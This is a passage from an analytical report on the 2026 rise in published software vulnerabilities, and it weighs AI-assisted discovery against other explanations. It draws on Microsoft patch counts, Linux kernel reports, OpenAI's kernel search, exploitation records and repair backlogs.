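Record-keeping is also a poor explanation for the second half of the year. In May, Gamblin forecast that GitHub and VulnCheck would together publish about 10,800 CVEs from May to December, and that the whole catalogue would gain about 39,200 from May to November. The catalogue actually gained 85,793 in that second period. For record-keeping to explain the difference, those two issuers or others like them would have had to publish over 46,000 more CVEs than he forecast. This is possible, since an organisation can issue a backlog in bulk, but it would require a second expansion several times the size of the first.

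Counts from a fixed group of issuers give a fairer comparison because new issuers can't inflate them. Poleg's *Critical and high severity cybersecurity vulnerabilities from major vendors* tracks serious flaws published by the security teams of twenty large technology companies. Their monthly counts were roughly flat in 2022 and 2023, rose slowly in 2024 and 2025, and climbed steeply in 2026. The rise was already under way in February, before Anthropic announced Mythos. It could still reflect a company in the group changing which of its own flaws it publishes, as Mozilla did when it stopped grouping hundreds of Firefox bugs under a few CVEs.

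### Microsoft's monthly patches

Microsoft releases most of its security fixes on the second Tuesday of each month. It fixed 1,093 flaws on 10 November 2026 and more than 1,400 the month before, compared with about 100 a month a year earlier, according to Krebs (2026), in *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*. KBY Technologies' *Patch Tuesday 2026* (2026), from a small British news site, counts every flaw in Microsoft's own products up to 30 November, including those published between the monthly releases:

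| Microsoft flaws | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January to June | 580 | 845 |
| July to November | 598 | 4,707 |
| Critical, January to November | 149 | 628 |
| Marked as exploited, January to November | 23 | 21 |

The critical flaws are the most useful part of this table, because a company that had only started listing more trivial bugs would have little reason to publish four times as many critical ones. Critical flaws peaked at 132 in September and fell to 80 in November, still far above the 2025 average of about 14 a month.

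Microsoft credits AI with helping to find and fix so many flaws, but doesn't say what share of them AI found. Its jump also came later than the bounty platforms' surge, which began in February. Microsoft published fewer flaws in January and February 2026 than in the same months of 2025, and the steep rise came in July. A delay is to be expected, since a monthly count records when Microsoft ships a fix, which can be months after someone found the flaw. The count therefore also depends on how fast Microsoft's engineers can write and test patches, which they now do partly with AI.

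Microsoft's extra 4,374 flaws make up only about 7% of the catalogue's increase over the first eleven months of 2025, so most of the rise came from other software.

### The Linux kernel

The best record of incoming reports outside a bounty comes from the security team for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers and, in modified form, Android phones. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle the reports, described the change in a comment that Willison (2026) reproduced in April. About two years earlier, the team's mailing list had received two or three reports a week. Over the following year that rose to perhaps ten a week, an increase Tarreau blamed entirely on AI slop. Since the start of 2026, the list had received five to ten reports a day, most of them correct, and the team had brought in more maintainers to handle them.

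Five a day is 35 a week, at least eleven times the old rate. Duplicates, which Tarreau said had never happened before, were arriving daily. If only 20 of the 35 reports were correct and seven of those were duplicates, the team would still get 13 distinct, correct reports a week, when it used to receive two or three reports of any kind. The team pays no bounty, so higher rewards can't explain the rise, though more people may well have started looking for bugs.

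Later changes in the number of reports to this list will be harder to interpret. Under Linux's current documentation, people who find flaws with AI should treat them as public and send them straight to the maintainers of the affected code, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*. Reports to the private list could therefore fall while discoveries continue to rise.

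The number of fixes has risen as well. In August, Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of Linux, published a chart of the CVEs fixed in each release. *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026), a Russian news item on the chart, puts the average at about 500 per release for versions 6.9 to 6.19. The figure passed 1,000 with version 7.0 and 1,500 with 7.2. The chart counts flaws by when they were fixed, not when they were introduced, so the rise doesn't mean that new versions of Linux are three times as buggy.

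Most kernel CVEs are weak evidence of serious flaws. Almost any kernel bug can affect a system's availability, for example by crashing it, so many ordinary fixes qualify for a CVE. In July the team published 432 CVEs in two days. SC Media's *Linux kernel security faces challenge with surge in CVEs* (2026) cites a security architect at Akamai, a large internet infrastructure company, who thinks reviewing and patching them one by one is becoming impractical.

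A search by OpenAI gives better evidence of severity. OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models found 1,724 Linux kernel vulnerabilities and built working exploits for 948 of them, each giving an ordinary user full control of the machine. These are apparently the same 1,724 flaws that GPT-6 Cyber later reproduced, which would mean they came from OpenAI's own search and not from existing public records. The work cost $1.21 million, or about $700 per vulnerability including the exploits.

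Most of the exploits worked only against a typical installation, but 21 gave full control of the hardened set-up that Google uses for kernelCTF, a contest for kernel exploits. Contestants had demonstrated only 26 such exploits there in all of 2026.

### How many entries credit AI

Some kernel CVE records mention AI. For example, four flaws in an Intel graphics driver are listed as found by AI-assisted analysis and confirmed by Intel's security staff. Such credits are rare across the CVE catalogue. VulnCheck had attributed 442 CVEs to Anthropic by 9 November, up from 40 in the spring, but only about 0.5% of the year's total.

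Josh Bressers of VulnCheck nevertheless thinks that AI-assisted searching drives "a majority of what we're seeing", as Cornelißen reports. His estimate can be consistent with the 442, because that count covers one company and CVE records don't have to list the tools a finder used. A researcher who found a flaw with a $20 AI subscription will usually be credited by name, with no mention of the AI. This also means nobody can check Bressers's estimate against the catalogue. The evidence for AI's role is the timing, the statements from Microsoft and the Linux maintainers, and the lack of another explanation large enough to account for the jump.

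### What attackers have done with the flaws

If researchers can find flaws more easily, attackers with the same tools should be able to as well. Records of actual attacks conflict on how much this has happened.

The number of Microsoft's flaws marked as exploited fell from 23 to 21 while the total rose nearly fivefold. The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists flaws, old and new, that it knows attackers have used in any product. According to KBY Technologies, CISA added 38 Microsoft flaws between January and November 2025 and 41 in the same months of 2026, a similarly small change. Across all vendors, it added an average of 18.9 flaws a month over three years and 30 in August 2026, according to SOCRadar's *CVE trends* (2026). The August figure is high, but CISA had added 32 in March 2025.

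Google's count of exploited flaws has risen more. Greig (2026) reports in the news article *Google* that the company's threat researchers recorded 141 flaws disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average therefore rose by two-thirds, from about 11 to about 18. The monthly average for all CVEs rose by nearly 80% over the same period, so by Google's figures exploitation rose almost as fast as disclosure.

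VulnCheck's figures point the same way. The company says that the exploited share of all CVEs has stayed at about 1.4%, but the total has doubled, so the number of exploited flaws has doubled too. Zero Day Clock, a public tracker that combines several lists, advises against dividing the number of exploited flaws by the number of CVEs. The number of CVEs grows partly because more organisations can issue them, which doesn't affect how many flaws attackers use.

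The difference between Microsoft and the rest may come from how people install the fixes. A single Windows update contains all of that month's fixes, so a machine that installs it is protected whether the update fixes 100 flaws or 1,000. Google found that attackers still concentrate on internet-facing business software and on devices at the edge of a network, which staff often have to update separately.

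Finding more flaws doesn't necessarily lead to more exploitation, for several other reasons. Attackers need only one way in, and many organisations leave old, well-known flaws unpatched for years, so a criminal group that already has plenty of usable flaws gains little from more. Many of the new flaws are also of limited use alone. Of the 1,093 that Microsoft fixed in November, 535 let an attacker gain more privileges on a device, which usually requires some access to it first. Finally, the first person to find a flaw may report it, so a fix can reach users before any attacker knows about it.

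Timing also explains some of the gap. Nearly half of Microsoft's 2026 flaws date from October and November, so attackers have had only weeks to exploit them, and investigators have had even less time to notice any attacks.

Publishing a fix can reveal the flaw, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. Childs, of the Zero Day Initiative, thinks AI is better at this than at finding new flaws in software whose source code is secret. He warns in *Microsoft fixes over 1,000 vulnerabilities in November Patch Tuesday* (Otto, 2026) that the small number of exploited zero-days doesn't mean there is less exploitation overall. Google's researchers agree that attackers seem to be using AI mainly to exploit flaws that are already public.

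In early 2026, an AI agent from the company Hacktron AI found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within a week. Attackers can move quickly after a disclosure, but we can't tell from one case whether the usual delay has shortened. Discovery can also help catch attackers. Greig (2026) reports in *Microsoft's Patch Tuesday surpasses 1,000 bugs for second month in a row* that a researcher using Claude found an Outlook bug, the only flaw in Microsoft's November release that attackers were already exploiting.

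Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) changed its assessment during November. At the start of the month, officials said experts hadn't yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in discoveries (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

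But those attacks don't show that attackers have made the same gains in discovery as researchers. The NCSC said that AI had made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers combined ready-made hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The tools gave them nothing that a typical attacker couldn't already get. An organisation that had installed its updates would have been much safer, regardless of how many new flaws researchers had found that month.

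### The growing backlog of repairs

A known flaw can still do harm until it is repaired. On HackerOne, the number of valid reports still open rose 131% from 2024 to 2026, even though customers fixed flaws faster. Although these figures come from bounties, they help explain the patch counts because they measure repairs.

The two trends are compatible. A hypothetical company starts with 20 open reports. In the first year it receives 100 valid reports and fixes 90, leaving 30 open. In the second year it receives 116 and fixes 100, leaving 46. The company fixed more flaws in the second year than in the first, but its backlog grew by 130% over the two years. New reports rose by only 16% from the first year to the second, about as much as HackerOne's yearly count of valid reports grew over a similar period. A large rise in the backlog therefore does not show that discovery rose as much.

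Claims of faster repair may also overstate the companies' progress. The usual measure is the average time from report to repair, which can include only repaired flaws. If engineers use AI to fix the easy flaws within days and leave the difficult ones open, the average falls while the difficult ones accumulate.

### Will the discoveries level off, as they do with fuzzing?

Fuzzing was an earlier way to find flaws in bulk. A fuzzer usually finds many flaws when someone first runs it on a program and far fewer later, because the flaws it is most likely to find turn up first.

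Suppose a program has 100 flaws and nobody adds new ones. Each month, a fuzzer has a 20% chance of finding each of the 50 easy flaws and a 1% chance of finding each of the 50 hard ones. After two years, someone replaces it with an AI tool that has a 10% monthly chance of finding each hard flaw and is no worse at finding the easy ones.

| Year | Tool | Flaws found | Flaws left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fuzzer | 52 | 48 |
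| 2 | Fuzzer | 8 | 40 |
| 3 | AI | 28 | 11 |
| 4 | AI | 8 | 3 |

The figures are averages, rounded separately. By the second year, the fuzzer has nearly stopped finding flaws, although 40 remain. The new tool then brings a second surge of discoveries, which fades for the same reason as the first.

Firefox's situation resembles the third year of this example. Mozilla had fuzzed the browser for years, yet its AI system found about nine times as many of the bugs fixed in April 2026 as fuzzing and other internal methods did. Fuzzing was still useful, but it had missed many flaws that a different method could find.

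Discoveries by AI tools could level off in the same way. The Linux team's duplicate reports show that people are already finding the same flaws, and old code has a limited number of them, so each fix leaves fewer to find. Torvalds suggested in November that the surge in patches might have peaked, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026), though the latest test version of Linux was still large, partly because he had held some code back from the previous version. The CVE total rose only 1% from October to November, and the number of high or critical entries fell by 6%.

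One month is little evidence, and the comparison with 2025 makes November look less like a peak. From October to November 2025, the CVE total fell by 29% and Microsoft's count fell by 61%. Over the same months in 2026, Microsoft's count fell by only 24%.

There are also good reasons to expect AI to keep finding flaws for longer than a fuzzer does. A fuzzer mostly detects crashes, whereas a model can also find other kinds of flaw, such as a program sending a password to the wrong server. Models also keep improving, and each better one can find flaws that the last one missed, as happened in successive scans of FFmpeg. Developers add new code every day, and some of it will contain mistakes, although fewer should get through at companies that check each change with AI before releasing it.

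Much existing code also remains unsearched. OpenAI found its 1,724 kernel flaws in 2.8 million lines of code, about 7% of the Linux kernel. If the rest were equally flawed, it would contain nearly 23,000 more. The true number is probably much lower, because OpenAI's agents chose that 7% as the most promising code to search. But even at a tenth of that density, Linux alone would have about 2,300 more flaws, and most software has had far less scrutiny.

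The published totals could also level off because people can't check and repair flaws any faster. Some maintainers have already asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. If many others do the same, the CVE count could stay flat for months while the number of flaws that researchers know about but haven't published keeps growing.
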